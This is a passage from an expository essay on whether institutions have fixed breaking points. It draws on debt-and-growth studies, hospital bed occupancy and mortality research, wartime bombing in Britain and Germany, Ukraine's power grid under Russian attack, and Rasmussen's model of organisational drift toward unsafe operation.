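Herndon, Ash and Pollin found three main problems in Reinhart and Rogoff's calculation of growth at high public debt. It left out the first post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had debts above 90% of GDP and growth was mostly good. A spreadsheet formula also stopped five rows too early and left out five countries, including Belgium, which had 25 years above 90%. Finally, each country's average counted equally, however many years it covered. Britain's 19 years above 90%, with average growth of 2.4%,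 had the same weight as New Zealand's one remaining year, 1951, when output fell by 7.6%.

The seven country averages in the top bracket were 2.9%, 2.4%, 2.4%, 1.0%, 0.7%, −2.0% and, for New Zealand's single year, −7.9% (a copying error for −7.6%). Their mean is −0.1%, and without New Zealand it is 1.2%. The spreadsheet error became the most famous of the mistakes, but on its own it lowers the corrected figure only from 2.2% to 1.9%. The missing years and the equal weighting together lower it to 0.3%.

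The table compares mean annual growth before and after the corrections, which include weighting every year equally.

| Debt as a share of GDP | Published, 1946–2009 | Corrected, 1946–2009 | Corrected, 1790–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| 30–60% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 60–90% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

In the post-war data, growth is still a percentage point lower when debt is above 90% of GDP than in the bracket below. Over the longer period, growth declines gradually as debt rises, and the drop at 90% is smaller than the one at 60%. Higher debt goes with slower growth in these figures, but growth does not fall sharply past a particular debt level.

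The Heritage Foundation's *Debt and Growth in a Time of Controversy*, from a conservative American think tank, defended the original work, arguing that the corrected medians remained close to the published ones. It also accepted that the original work does not address causation. A recession cuts tax revenue and raises spending, so slow growth can cause high debt as well as result from it. A follow-up study by Reinhart, Reinhart and Rogoff, described in NBER's *Debt Overhangs*, tried to reduce this problem by looking only at periods when debt had stayed above 90% for more than five years. That excludes ordinary recessions, but not a long decline in growth that pushes up the debt.

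Later studies did not find a universal debt threshold. In *Debt and Growth: Is There a Magic Threshold?* (2014), the International Monetary Fund economists Pescatori, Sandri and Simon found no level of debt above which growth in the following years fell dramatically. Countries with high but falling debt grew about as fast as those with lower debt. In *Is There a Debt-Threshold Effect on Output Growth?* (2017), Chudik, Mohaddes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about thresholds, but found that a lasting build-up of debt slows growth.

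### One limit for all or one for each

These studies tested for a universal threshold, meaning one number for every institution of a certain type at all times. Someone who believes in limits can reply that thresholds are local, each belonging to one institution at one moment. Each battalion might have a definite breakpoint on a given morning even if no two battalions share it, just as each pelvis in the Virginia experiment had its own breaking force.

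Pooled records can't refute this reply. Suppose every battalion has an exact breakpoint, and these breakpoints are normally distributed around 30% losses with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then 16% of battalions will have given up by the time they have lost 20% of their people, half by 30%, and 84% by 40%. Pooled records would show the same smooth curve if the battalions were identical and had no exact breakpoint, only a gradually rising risk of giving up.

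But a belief in local thresholds can easily become impossible to test. If one government falls when 2% of its people protest, a believer can say its limit was 2%, and if another survives 6%, that its limit was higher. A limit worked out from the outcome will always fit that outcome, but it can't be used to warn anyone beforehand. Helmbold assumed common break curves partly because the available records were unlikely to be enough to test a theory in which every battle had its own curves.

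To test whether institutions share a universal threshold or have their own local limits, researchers would have to estimate each institution's limit before it came under strain. For battalions, they could record sleep, leadership, communications and whether the unit could retreat, then predict the share of casualties at which each battalion would break. If there is a universal threshold, failures will cluster around one share of casualties, and the separate predictions will add nothing. If limits are local and the predictions are good, battalions will fail at different shares of casualties, but each will fail close to its own predicted breakpoint. If failures fit neither pattern, the predictions may be poor, or battalions may wear down gradually without any definite limit. Researchers could then learn more by following the same units through several battles.

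Debt provides some evidence of this kind. Reinhart and Rogoff suggest that interest rates can rise suddenly when a country reaches its own ceiling. They report that more than half of emerging countries' defaults on external debt since 1970 happened at debt levels that would have met a 60% limit. Japan's public debt was above 90% from 1999 to 2009 without a default. These facts fit different ceilings rather than a single one. A country's ceiling can also move without a change in its debt. In July 2012 the president of the European Central Bank promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and interest rates on Spanish and Italian debt soon fell, although neither government owed any less.

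A threshold could also apply to a class of institutions, rather than to all of them or only one. The losing sides in Helmbold's battles gave up at average losses of about 16% where they could withdraw and 29% where they were trapped, so a commander who knew which kind of battle to expect would have had a better estimate than the overall average. The rise and fall in the effect of protest does not depend on any single region, which suggests that many autocracies became more vulnerable, and later less so, at around the same time. A threshold for one class of institutions in one period may be easier to estimate than hundreds of separate ones, but it can go out of date. For example, the effect of protest on democracy was close to its peak in the late 1990s but was no longer detectable by 2015.

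## Hospital occupancy as a limit with a stable cause and a shifting value

Hospital occupancy may be the closest to a limit of the human body of all the institutional limits people have tried to quantify. People fall ill at unpredictable times and take unpredictable lengths of time to recover, and that will still be true in 2050. So a hospital that is nearly full on average will sometimes have more patients than beds. Planners can count the patients and the beds, and nobody is deliberately sending patients to the weakest hospital. Health authorities have long treated 85% occupancy as a safe limit for hospitals in general, but the percentage at which shortages start varies, even though their cause is the same everywhere.

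### Why trouble starts before the last bed is full

Imagine a hospital with one scanner. Let *s* be the average length of a scan and *λ* the number of patients who arrive per hour, so that the scanner is busy for a share *ρ* = *λs* of the time. A new patient finds *N* others there on average and has to wait for all of them. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory about random arrivals and varying scan lengths, the average wait is *W* = *Ns*. The number of patients present also equals the arrival rate times the time each one spends there, so *N* = *λ*(*W* + *s*). Combining the two gives *W* = *ρ*(*W* + *s*), and therefore

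*W* = *s* × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)

The factor *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) is 4 when the scanner is busy 80% of the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. If a scan takes half an hour, the average wait is two hours at 80%, four and a half at 90% and nine and a half at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% lets the hospital scan about 6% more patients but more than doubles the wait. Waits grow like this because the hospital cannot use Monday's idle scanner time for Tuesday's patients.

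A ward has many beds, so it copes better. The average number of beds its patients need, *R*, is the number admitted per day times the average stay. If 20 patients arrive each day and stay for five days, *R* is 100. The number needed on a given day varies around that average, and if patients arrive independently of each other, its standard deviation is √*R*. A common planning rule therefore sets

beds = *R* + *β*√*R*

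where *β* is the number of standard deviations the hospital keeps spare. The table uses *β* = 1, and adds the number of beds each hospital would have if it aimed for 85% occupancy instead.

| Average beds needed (*R*) | Beds with *β* = 1 | Occupancy with *β* = 1 | Beds at 85% occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 83% | 29 |
| 100 | 110 | 91% | 118 |
| 400 | 420 | 95% | 471 |

With *β* = 1, between 22% and 25% of arriving patients would wait for a bed in each of the three hospitals, although their occupancies range from 83% to 95%. A hospital with four times as many patients needs only twice as many spare beds. If all three aimed for 85% occupancy, about a third of patients would wait in the smallest and almost nobody in the largest, which would be paying for 51 more beds than the rule requires. If a quarter of patients waiting is too many, a hospital can choose a larger *β*. The right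 value depends on how much harm a delay does and how much an empty bed costs, so it is a policy choice, like the 10% risk of serious injury in road safety.

An occupancy figure can be misleading because the risk of having no free bed also depends on the number of beds. The Strategy Unit (2024), a group of analysts in England's National Health Service (NHS), calculated that with 34 beds, a children's unit in Greater Manchester would be 54% full on average and have no free bed about 0.1% of the time. Cutting the unit to 22 beds to save money would raise average occupancy to 85%, the supposedly safe figure, but every bed would then be full 34% of the time. By the same formula, a pool of 200 beds at 85% occupancy would be full only about 1.5% of the time.

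Safe occupancy also depends on whether the hospital can schedule its patients. According to *A Model to Compare International Hospital Bed Numbers*, a day surgery unit can run at close to 100% during its opening hours because it draws patients from a waiting list, while maternity, newborn and critical care units need to stay far below 85%.

The square-root rule assumes that the average number of arrivals stays the same, but more people fall ill in winter. It also leaves out changes in occupancy during the day. *Addressing the Knowledge Deficit in Hospital Bed Planning* points out that hospitals traditionally count patients at midnight, around the time when occupancy is lowest. A hospital's yearly average of midnight counts can therefore be comfortably below its capacity even if it has no free beds at 11 a.m. on most days in January.

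### Where the 85% target came from

Nobody seems to know who first proposed the 85% figure. *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers* says that people often cite a 1999 simulation by Bagust, Place and Posnett to support it. The simulation modelled a single pool of 200 medical beds, with an artificially small difference between summer and winter. Patients began to have trouble getting a bed immediately when average occupancy was between 80% and 85%, and crises began at around 90%. Queueing theory gives similar results for a pool of that size, with 0.1% of patients turned away at 83% occupancy, 1% at 90% and 3% at 93%. Health officials then applied the 85% figure to whole hospitals, which consist of many smaller pools.

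Keegan (2010), in *Hospital bed occupancy*, argued that Australian hospitals should plan with a target of 85%, at least initially, because clinical observations suggested care could suffer above that level. Crowded hospitals had also seen more infections and longer waits for admission. This is a reasonable case for a rough figure where planners have nothing better, but 85% leaves too many beds empty in a large pool and too few in a small one. Small units, which have little slack, therefore get the least protection. Pratt and Wood, in *Addressing overestimation and insensitivity in the 85% target for average bed occupancy*, likewise questioned using one target for wards that work under very different conditions.

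Authorities have not agreed on a replacement. Britain's National Audit Office described occupancy of about 85% as efficient in 2013, while NHS planning guidance for 2020/21 set a maximum of 92%. Swedish guidelines set targets of 85% for unplanned care and 95% for planned care, which fits the theory better because planned admissions vary less. *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices* (Linder, Winblad and Isaksson, 2026) describes 85% as a still common but contested target.

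In the Swedish region that Linder and colleagues studied, seven of nine hospitals averaged more than 85% occupancy between 2015 and early 2020, and one averaged 103.6%. Occupancy can exceed 100% because the region counts staffed beds, and the chief physician of each department generally decides how many patients its staff can reasonably look after. When a department fills up, its managers can place patients in another specialty's ward. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, the researchers found that this was 46% more likely on days when occupancy was above 115% than when it was below 85%. So 100% occupancy reflects a doctor's judgment of how much the staff can handle, rather than a physical limit like the breaking force of a pelvis.

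### When crowding starts to cost lives

Queueing theory predicts how many patients will wait, but estimating how many will die requires patient records. *Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2015) used records from 2004 and 2005 for 82,280 patients in 83 German hospitals. Each patient had one of six dangerous conditions, such as a stroke, a heart attack or pneumonia. For each of a patient's first seven days, the study used the highest occupancy the department had reached since the patient's admission to estimate the risk of death, adjusting for age, other illnesses, the season and the department itself.

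The researchers fitted a line that could bend once and estimated the position of the bend from the data. Crowding had no detectable effect on the risk of death until occupancy reached 92.5%, after which the risk rose steeply. When they allowed the line to bend in up to nine places, a single bend still fitted best. They attributed 78 of the 4,247 deaths to occupancy above 92.5%. That is fewer than one in fifty of all deaths, but about one in seven of the deaths among patients who had been in a department that full.

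Doctors in a full hospital may send healthier patients home early. The remaining patients would then be sicker on average, and a larger share of them would die even if crowding harmed nobody. Kuntz and colleagues accounted for this by keeping discharged patients in the analysis as survivors until the seventh day. They also modelled discharge and death together, and the tipping point was almost the same, at 92.4%.

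They attribute the bend to the hospital running out of buffers. The first is its empty beds. As these fill, managers pay for overtime, hire temporary nurses and cancel planned operations, and the staff work harder. The sickest patients get the care they need until these options run out. Then doctors and nurses have to cut corners even with seriously ill patients. They also make more mistakes, because stress hormones impair memory and attention. This account links the hospital's limit to a bodily one, the amount of strain a nurse can bear. But the occupancy at which nurses reach their limit depends on how many of them there are and how much help the managers can find.

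The 92.5% figure is a percentage of each department's highest midnight patient count during the observation period. The researchers treated that count as full capacity because they had no reliable count of the beds in use. If a department with 40 beds had 36 patients at its busiest midnight, its tipping point would be about 33 patients, or 83% of its beds. If another department with 40 beds once had 44 patients, its tipping point would be about 41, which is more than its number of beds. A health authority that banned occupancy above 92.5% of beds would therefore be enforcing a different limit from the one the study measured.

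The 95% confidence interval, from 88.9% to 96.0%, expresses uncertainty about a single tipping point assumed to be the same for all 256 departments. If each department has its own threshold, the interval does not show how widely those thresholds vary.

In *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality*, Sharma, Moffa and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 1.1 million admissions to 102 Swiss hospitals over a year and gave each hospital its own occupancy threshold. The thresholds ranged from 42.1% to 95.9% and averaged 83.1%. Each additional day that a patient spent in a hospital while it was above its threshold raised the odds of dying within 14 days by 2%.

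Sharma and colleagues did not estimate these thresholds from deaths. They set each one at the hospital's own 85th percentile of occupancy, the level it reached or exceeded on about 15% of days, because that percentile fitted better than the others they tried. They also measured occupancy against the hospital's busiest day of the year, so a small hospital with one exceptional day would get a low threshold even if it was never short of a bed. The low end of the range therefore does not show that some hospitals become dangerous when they are less than half full. The result is good evidence that patients do somewhat worse when a hospital is unusually busy by its own standards, but it does not show at what occupancy any particular hospital becomes unsafe.

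Some of the apparent effect of crowding may come from differences between hospitals. *The association between bed occupancy rates and hospital quality* (Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani, 2022) followed about 150 English hospital trusts, organisations that run one or more hospitals, from 2010 to 2018. Trusts that were five percentage points fuller had 1.1% more deaths overall and 3.1% more after emergency surgery, and their patients gained slightly less from hip and knee replacements. The study found no association between occupancy and emergency readmissions or deaths from heart attacks, strokes or hip fractures.

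The study then compared trusts that were usually fuller with trusts that were usually emptier, and separately compared fuller and emptier years in the same trust. Within the same trust, only surgical deaths still rose with occupancy, and the estimated effect of a fuller year on overall mortality was close to zero. Perhaps the trusts that are always full are also badly managed, and patients die there for that reason. If so, adding beds to those trusts might not save many lives.

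But Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani used yearly averages, which are a poor way to look for a tipping point. A trust that averages 89% might run at 89% all year, or at 87% for ten months and 99% for two. If patients die mainly on the fullest days, these two trusts will have different death rates despite having the same average. The German result can therefore be right even though overall mortality in English trusts did not rise in their fuller years. The German researchers also compared each department with itself, so a badly managed department could not have produced the bend just by being full all the time.

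### What happened when hospitals added beds

The Covid-19 pandemic tested whether hospitals could raise their limit by adding beds. *Hospital bed capacity and usage across secondary healthcare providers in England* (Mateen, Wilde and colleagues, 2021) covers late March to early June 2020. England began that period with 4,123 beds suitable for mechanical ventilation, and the NHS converted other beds to add 2,711 more at the peak. Patients never occupied more than 62% of this enlarged capacity, which left plenty of room. But 62% of 6,834 beds is about 4,240, slightly more than England had at the start, so the same number of patients might have filled the original capacity.

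The national figure also hid local shortages. Of 125 trusts, 87 at some point had more ventilator patients than their original beds could hold, and 23 filled their surge beds as well. Those 23 trusts were completely full for a total of 81 days, and on all but five of those days a neighbouring trust had a free bed. The field hospitals built for the emergency did little to help. The one in London had space for 4,000 beds in theory, but opened at most 112 and never had more than 66 patients. Converting beds also left hospitals with about 8,500 fewer ordinary beds at the lowest point, but they did not run short of these because so many other patients stayed away or had their treatment postponed.

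Mateen and colleagues counted a bed only if it had funding and enough staff. This excludes beds in storage, but it does not show that the staff were as skilled as before. Six beds would all count as staffed even if two intensive care nurses, who used to look after one patient each, now supervised all six with help from operating theatre staff.

Wilde, Mellan and colleagues (2021), in *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk*, studied 7,133 intensive care patients in 89 English trusts between April and December 2020. The risk of death rose steadily with occupancy, without any threshold. The odds of death were 59% higher at full occupancy than at zero when occupancy was measured against all the beds available that day, including surge beds. They rose by 31% for each additional 100% of occupancy when it was measured against the beds a trust had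 before the pandemic.

The two measures can give very different results for the same unit. Suppose a trust had 20 intensive care beds before the pandemic and now has 40, with 30 patients in them. It then converts another 20 beds to intensive care, while the number of patients stays the same. Applying the two published odds ratios gives the following results.

| | 40 beds | 60 beds |
|---|---|---|
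| Patients | 30 | 30 |
| Occupancy of original beds | 150% | 150% |
| Occupancy of all beds | 75% | 50% |
| Increase in odds of death, by original beds | 50% | 50% |
| Increase in odds of death, by all beds | 42% | 26% |

The trust has made its patients considerably safer if occupancy is calculated from all its beds, but no safer if it is calculated from the original beds alone. The first answer is probably closer to the truth if the 20 extra beds come with trained nurses, and the second if they come only with ventilators. The data contain no staffing figures, so they cannot show which is right. Wilde and colleagues suggest that some of the deaths could be explained by the use of non-specialist staff and by staff absence, which was three times its normal rate of 4% at the peak of the first wave. They also lacked measurements of how ill each patient was on arrival, so they could not show that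 crowding itself caused the deaths.

Anderegg, Panczak and colleagues (2022) found a threshold in *Survival among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Switzerland*, which compared survival during the second wave with the share of the country's intensive care beds in use. When occupancy was 70% or lower, about 81% of hospital patients survived for 40 days after their positive test. Survival fell as occupancy rose above 70%, to an estimated 78.2% in their model at 80% occupancy, just above the highest level the country experienced. The researchers estimated that 137 people died who would have lived if occupancy had stayed at 70%, with a plausible range of 27 to 242.

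The 70% threshold applies to all intensive care beds, including those added for the pandemic. It equals about 85% of the certified beds, which Switzerland maintains permanently. For example, with 820 certified beds and 180 added ones, 700 patients would fill 70% of all beds and 85% of the certified beds. The match with the 85% target is a coincidence and doesn't support the target, because the Swiss figure would have been different if the hospitals had added more or fewer beds.

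The Swiss threshold is also less precise than the German tipping point. Anderegg and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, so 70% is roughly where the curve starts to bend, not a separately estimated break. They had only national occupancy figures. When Switzerland was at 75%, one hospital may have been turning patients away while another had a third of its beds free, and patients may have died only in the full one. A gradual rise in risk in each hospital could produce much the same national curve as a sharp threshold that different hospitals reached on different days. The researchers say the threshold may be specific to Switzerland and to that wave.

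### What a planner can calculate and what a hospital must measure

Hospital designers can rely on the theory's predictions that waits will grow steeply as a hospital fills, that small units will need a larger share of spare beds than big ones, and that units that share beds will need fewer in total. Kuntz and colleagues estimated that if German hospitals within about 30 kilometres of each other had pooled their capacity, they would have prevented about a third of the deaths due to crowding without adding beds. This estimate leaves out the cost and risk of moving patients. They also found that equipping extra beds but staffing them only on the fullest days would cost about 0.8 million euros per life saved, compared with 1.4 million for beds with permanent staff. The lower figure assumes the hospital can find trained people at short notice, which is hardest in an epidemic, when other hospitals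 need them too.

The theory does not supply *R*, and a small change in *R* can use up the whole margin. In the hospital with 20 admissions a day, an average stay of five days and 110 beds, a 5% rise in admissions in winter increases the share of patients who have to wait from about a quarter to about a half. If instead the average stay lengthens by half a day, perhaps because care homes have no room for people who are ready to leave, *R* becomes 110 and the hospital has no spare beds. The queue would then keep growing until doctors sent patients home early or ambulances took them elsewhere. Closing ten beds for lack of nurses would have the same effect. The hospital therefore has to track admissions, length of stay and staffed beds separately for each pool and each season.

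A hospital would find it much harder to identify the occupancy at which mortality among its own patients starts to rise. Kuntz and colleagues calculated that if crowding raises mortality from 5% to 5.5% and 15% of patients experience it, researchers would need more than 85,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The average hospital in their study contributed about 1,000 patients with the six conditions over one or two years, so a single hospital would need at least 85 years of records, and its staff and most of its buildings would change in that time. Kuntz and colleagues suggest using less serious but more common events, such as falls, medication errors and readmissions. A hospital could plot these against the number of patients per nurse and see within a year or two where they begin to rise.

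A hospital also has to repeat these measurements after it expands. In *Solutions for improved hospital-wide patient flows*, an interview study, managers said that extra beds and staff were soon fully used and that occupancy returned to its old level. The new beds help patients who would otherwise have gone without, but the spare capacity they were meant to provide disappears. The clinical director of a large medical department told Kuntz and colleagues that it would be useful to know what moves the tipping point, and suggested culture, technology, experience and the staff's mix of skills. They could not answer that question from their data, which had no daily staffing figures.

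## How adaptation and investment raise limits and efficiency lowers them

A hospital's tipping point can shift when its staff, equipment or working habits change, but peacetime records seldom show by how much or how fast. Wars provide better evidence, because the loads are extreme, governments count the damage, and officials sometimes write down beforehand how much they think people can bear.

### Britain's forecast of fifty casualties a ton

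Between the wars, British planners expected every ton of German bombs to kill or injure fifty people. *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Titmuss's official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), traces the figure to sixteen night raids on London in 1917–18. The Air Staff divided 1,088 casualties by 21 tons of bombs and rounded the result, 52, to 50. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the number came from, but they kept using it in their calculations. In 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department raised it to 72 after a few raids on Barcelona. One committee assumed that bombing would kill 600,000 people and injure another 1.2 million in sixty days. A group of eminent London psychiatrists thought that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's figures, that meant 3 to 4 million cases of panic, hysteria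 and similar conditions within six months.

The heavy raids began in September 1940. According to *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter, a ton of bombs on a large British city caused between 15 and 20 casualties. Over the whole war, bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 civilians and injured about 235,000. The expected wave of mental illness did not occur. *Argument of Strain* reports that fewer people went to hospitals and clinics with neurotic illnesses during the raids than before them. By 1941 the suicide rate among women was a fifth below its level in the mid-1930s. Workers whose homes the bombs had made permanently uninhabitable missed about six days of work on average.

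### Adaptation or a bad forecast

Adaptation explains only part of this difference, because the planners had been wrong about the load as well as the limit. They thought London might receive almost 10,000 tons of bombs in the first fortnight, but it received about 8,200 tons by the end of 1941. Nobody knows, therefore, how Londoners would have coped with the attack the planners feared.

The casualty rate was also too high from the start. Titmuss found that the 1,088 casualties included 130 people hit by Britain's own anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush for a shelter. The official history of the air war put the weight of bombs at about 24.5 tons, not 21. With both corrections, the rate falls from 52 to 38 casualties a ton. By mid-1939 the Home Office had figures for almost the whole bombing of Barcelona, which gave a rate of 17.2, almost exactly the rate in the Blitz.

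Adaptation probably accounts for much of the remaining gap between 38 and the actual 15 to 20. In December 1940, only about half of the people in several south London boroughs with a shelter close by were using it. The Ministry of Home Security estimated that if all of them had, deaths and serious injuries from a common type of bomb would have halved. This implies that a shelter cut a person's risk by about two-thirds, so the half who used one had already reduced the total by a third. Applying that reduction to the corrected rate would lower it from 38 to about 25. The reduction is an upper estimate, because many Londoners had sheltered in 1917–18 too. Evacuation would have lowered the rate further, since a bomb hurts fewer people where fewer people live. Barcelona had also dug shelters, so its low rate includes some adaptation.

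For mental health, the psychiatrists seem mostly to have underestimated a limit that was already high. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona told the Ministry of Health that the civil war had brought no marked increase in acute mental illness there. But Londoners did also adjust. About 1.4 million people left Greater London around the outbreak of war, before any bombs fell, compared with about 900,000 in the year that included the Blitz. By November 1940 six in ten people in central London were sleeping in their own homes. Others slept in tube stations, which the government had not wanted as shelters, or walked out of bombed towns each evening to sleep. Titmuss thought that knowing these escapes were available helped even people who never used them. Clinic records cannot show how many people suffered without seeking help, and he accepted that some harm might appear only after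 the war.

The same planners had prepared for mass burials and panic but underestimated the damage to housing and how many people would need somewhere to live. For each person killed, bombs drove about 35 out of their homes, and by June 1941 about 2.25 million people had been homeless at least temporarily.

### German arms output

Germany endured a far heavier attack. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a team of civilians and officers who followed the Allied armies into Germany, estimated that bombing killed at least 305,000 people there and made 7.5 million homeless. Its interviewers found that morale had deteriorated badly. People had lost faith in their leaders and wanted the war to end, yet most kept going to work. They were speaking to the victors after a defeat, and may have exaggerated how early they turned against the regime. But the production records show that German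 industry could keep producing long after its workers had lost hope.

Arms output tripled after Albert Speer became armaments minister in early 1942. The Survey attributed this more to idle capacity than to German efficiency. Many factories ran a single shift, relatively few women worked in industry, and some machines were unused. A leaner economy would have had less coping capacity, meaning the resources, such as idle machines and full warehouses, that an institution or society can use at once to absorb a shock and recover.

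The ball-bearing industry shows how Germany used this capacity. Plants around Schweinfurt made about half the country's bearings. After an American raid in August 1943, their output fell to 35% of its earlier level. The Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in a second raid in October, so they stayed away for four months. Managers spread production over more sites, engineers redesigned equipment to use other bearings, and factories drew on their stocks. Output was back to normal by the autumn of 1944, and the Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production. Aircraft makers recovered even faster. Their plants suffered the heaviest raids in February 1944, yet the German air force accepted more planes in March than it had in January.

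Synthetic oil plants were too large and complex to divide up like this. The biggest, at Leuna, was back in partial operation about ten days after the first raid on it, in May 1944, but the bombers kept returning. If repair crews restore *q* percentage points of capacity a day, and a raid every *A* days shuts the plant completely, capacity climbs from zero to *qA* before each raid and averages

*qA*/2

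After a raid on 7 July, Leuna's crews restored 53% of capacity in 12 days. After the next, on 20 July, they restored 35% in seven. They worked at a similar rate both times, between four and five percentage points a day, but had less time after the second raid. At five points a day, a plant shut down by bombing every 20 days would average 50% of capacity, and one shut down every five days would average only 12.5%. Repairs slowed in the autumn, and Leuna averaged 9% of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. Aviation fuel production at Germany's synthetic plants fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September.

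The railways failed next. Weekly freight car loadings fell from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945, and undamaged factories had to stop because they received no coal. Speer's expansion had used up some of the economy's slack, and splitting production between sites had made factories more dependent on trains. But the Allies also dropped three times as many bombs on Germany in the second half of 1944 as in all of 1943, so it is impossible to say how much of the collapse came from a lower limit and how much from a greater load.

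### Ukraine's power system, winter by winter

Allied planners left Germany's power stations alone, partly because they believed that operators could always reroute electricity from elsewhere. The Survey concluded that they were wrong and that the loss of 45 large plants would have removed almost 40% of generating capacity. Russia has been attacking power stations in Ukraine since October 2022.

The table shows the capacity that Ukraine's operators could turn on when needed. Most of the figures come from *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its members on energy policy. The January 2026 figures come from the IEA's *Energy System Resilience*.

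| Winter | Generating capacity (GW) | Peak demand (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | About 19, after the loss of 19 of the pre-war 38 to occupation, destruction and damage | No figure given |
| 2023/24 | 12 after attacks in spring 2024 | 18 |
| 2024/25 | About 15 after repairs | 16.5 |
| 2025/26 | 17.6 expected in October, about 11 in mid-January | 18 |

Demand matters as much as supply in Ukraine's power system. Before the winter of 2024/25, the IEA warned that Ukraine could be as much as 6 GW short if demand reached 18.5 GW. Mild weather kept the peak 2 GW below that level. The next winter was exceptionally harsh, and Russia attacked more heavily. In January 2026, parts of Kyiv and other areas had no electricity for at least 17 hours a day.

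*Racing against the next winter* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, estimates that Russian strikes damaged or destroyed about 9 GW of Ukraine's capacity in the winter of 2025/26, more than half of what had been available beforehand. Crews had partially restored 3.5 GW by 5 March, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026). Over five months, Ukraine lost about 1.8 GW a month and regained about 0.7 GW a month. Repairs temporarily outpaced losses between December and January, when Green Deal Ukraina's *Winter outlook 2025/2026* (2026) reports a net gain of about 1.4 GW.

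Ukraine's government planned to repair 4 GW of capacity before the winter of 2026/27 and build another 1.5 GW of small plants. It also told each region to draw up a resilience plan for heat, water, sewage and electricity. Helme's *Russia keeps striking Ukraine’s energy system* (2026) reports that these plans were only 47% complete on 1 September. In October President Zelensky counted 76 strikes on electricity, oil and gas sites in a week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*. In *Росія намагається розєднати енергосистему України а імпорт критично дорожчає* (2026), the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports forecasts of a shortage of 2.57 to 6 GW this winter.

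### What took hours, months and years

OSW notes that crews can usually repair drone damage within several to a dozen hours, because drones carry too little explosive to destroy a large installation. Missiles do much more harm. In early February 2026 they completely destroyed Kyiv's Darnytska plant, which supplied both electricity and heat, and about 1,100 apartment buildings permanently lost their source of heating. Crews rebuilt the Trypilska plant after it was destroyed in spring 2024, but in September 2025, soon after it was ready, 19 drones severely damaged it in a single attack. EconoTimes' *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* (2026) reports that many of the stations hit will not run again before summer 2027.

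A stockpile of spare transformers raises the limit only until it runs out. Crews can repair a substation in days if they have a spare in the warehouse, but the repair can take many months if a factory has to build one. Ukraine had built up stocks, but by January 2026 energy companies had none left, according to an appeal for equipment, *Request for help from the embassy January 2026* (2026).

Imports have helped more than any other single measure. Ukraine joined the European grid in March 2022, three weeks after the invasion, but engineers had been preparing for the switch for about five years. Firm import capacity rose from 2.1 GW in December 2024 to 2.45 GW by spring 2026. In the winter of 2025/26, imports met about a fifth of consumption. The Ministry of Energy plans to add 1.5 GW over two years with new links to Romania, Poland and Slovakia. But LB.ua reports that high prices are holding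 imports back this winter, and damaged lines inside Ukraine can stop power that arrives in the west from reaching the east.

Physical protection also takes varying amounts of time to build. Workers can surround a transformer with sandbags and stone-filled cages within days, which stops flying fragments. Concrete shelters that can stop drones take months, and enclosing a whole site against missiles takes years, if it is possible at all. Large power stations can't be fully enclosed in concrete, so they depend on air defence. According to OSW, Ukraine's only means of stopping ballistic missiles was the Patriot interceptor, of which it had received about 650 since 2022. In the first two weeks of the war in Iran in 2026, the countries fighting there used more of these interceptors than manufacturers make in a year. That war lowered the Ukrainian grid's limit by using up interceptors the grid depended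 on for protection.

Small generators are harder to destroy because there are so many of them. By December 2025, Ukraine had received 566 cogeneration units, which produce both heat and electricity, and 368 modular boiler houses from its partners, according to the Razumkov Centre's *Ukraine's Energy Sector in December 2025* (2026). NV's *Ukraine repairs third of damage done to energy system, minister says* (2026) reports that about 900 MW of small-scale generation was running by March 2026. That is only a tenth of the capacity Russia had knocked out over the winter, but a small unit can keep a hospital or a pumping station running while the surrounding district has no power. In September 2025, DTEK, the country's largest private energy company, opened batteries at six sites that can power 600,000 homes for two hours. This is long enough to cover an evening peak but not to replace a power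 station for a week.

The largest repairs take several months, so the ministry had to start in spring to be ready for winter. OSW warned in April that Russia could wait until autumn and hit the repaired plants when it was too late to fix them again before winter. The outages also do damage. Repeatedly switching equipment off and on wears it out faster. In Kyiv, crews had to drain the heating pipes of unheated buildings, and many old pipes burst when hot water returned.

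### How ordinary work drifts towards the limit

Limits also fall in peacetime. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured an organisation's work as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first makes the organisation fail financially, crossing the second gives staff more work than they will accept, and crossing the third, the boundary of safe operation, leads to accidents. Managers move the work away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff move it away from the second by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both unintentionally push it towards the third.

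One of Rasmussen's examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sailed with its bow doors open and capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing 193 people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer responsible for checking them had already gone to his post on the bridge, a practice encouraged by the company's pressure for prompt departures. The captain could not see the doors, and the company had rejected captains' requests for a warning light on the bridge. Each of these decisions saved some time or money, and the ferries had sailed safely many times before.

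Such drift is hard to notice in an organisation with several layers of protection. Suppose a daily operation has three independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in a hundred, and an accident happens only if every safeguard in use fails. With all three in use, that happens once in a million days. If staff stop using one to save time, the rate rises a hundredfold, to once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years, but most people who work there will still never see an accident. If they drop a second, they can expect one about every three months. An organisation that learns only from incidents could therefore lose most of its margin before one occurs.

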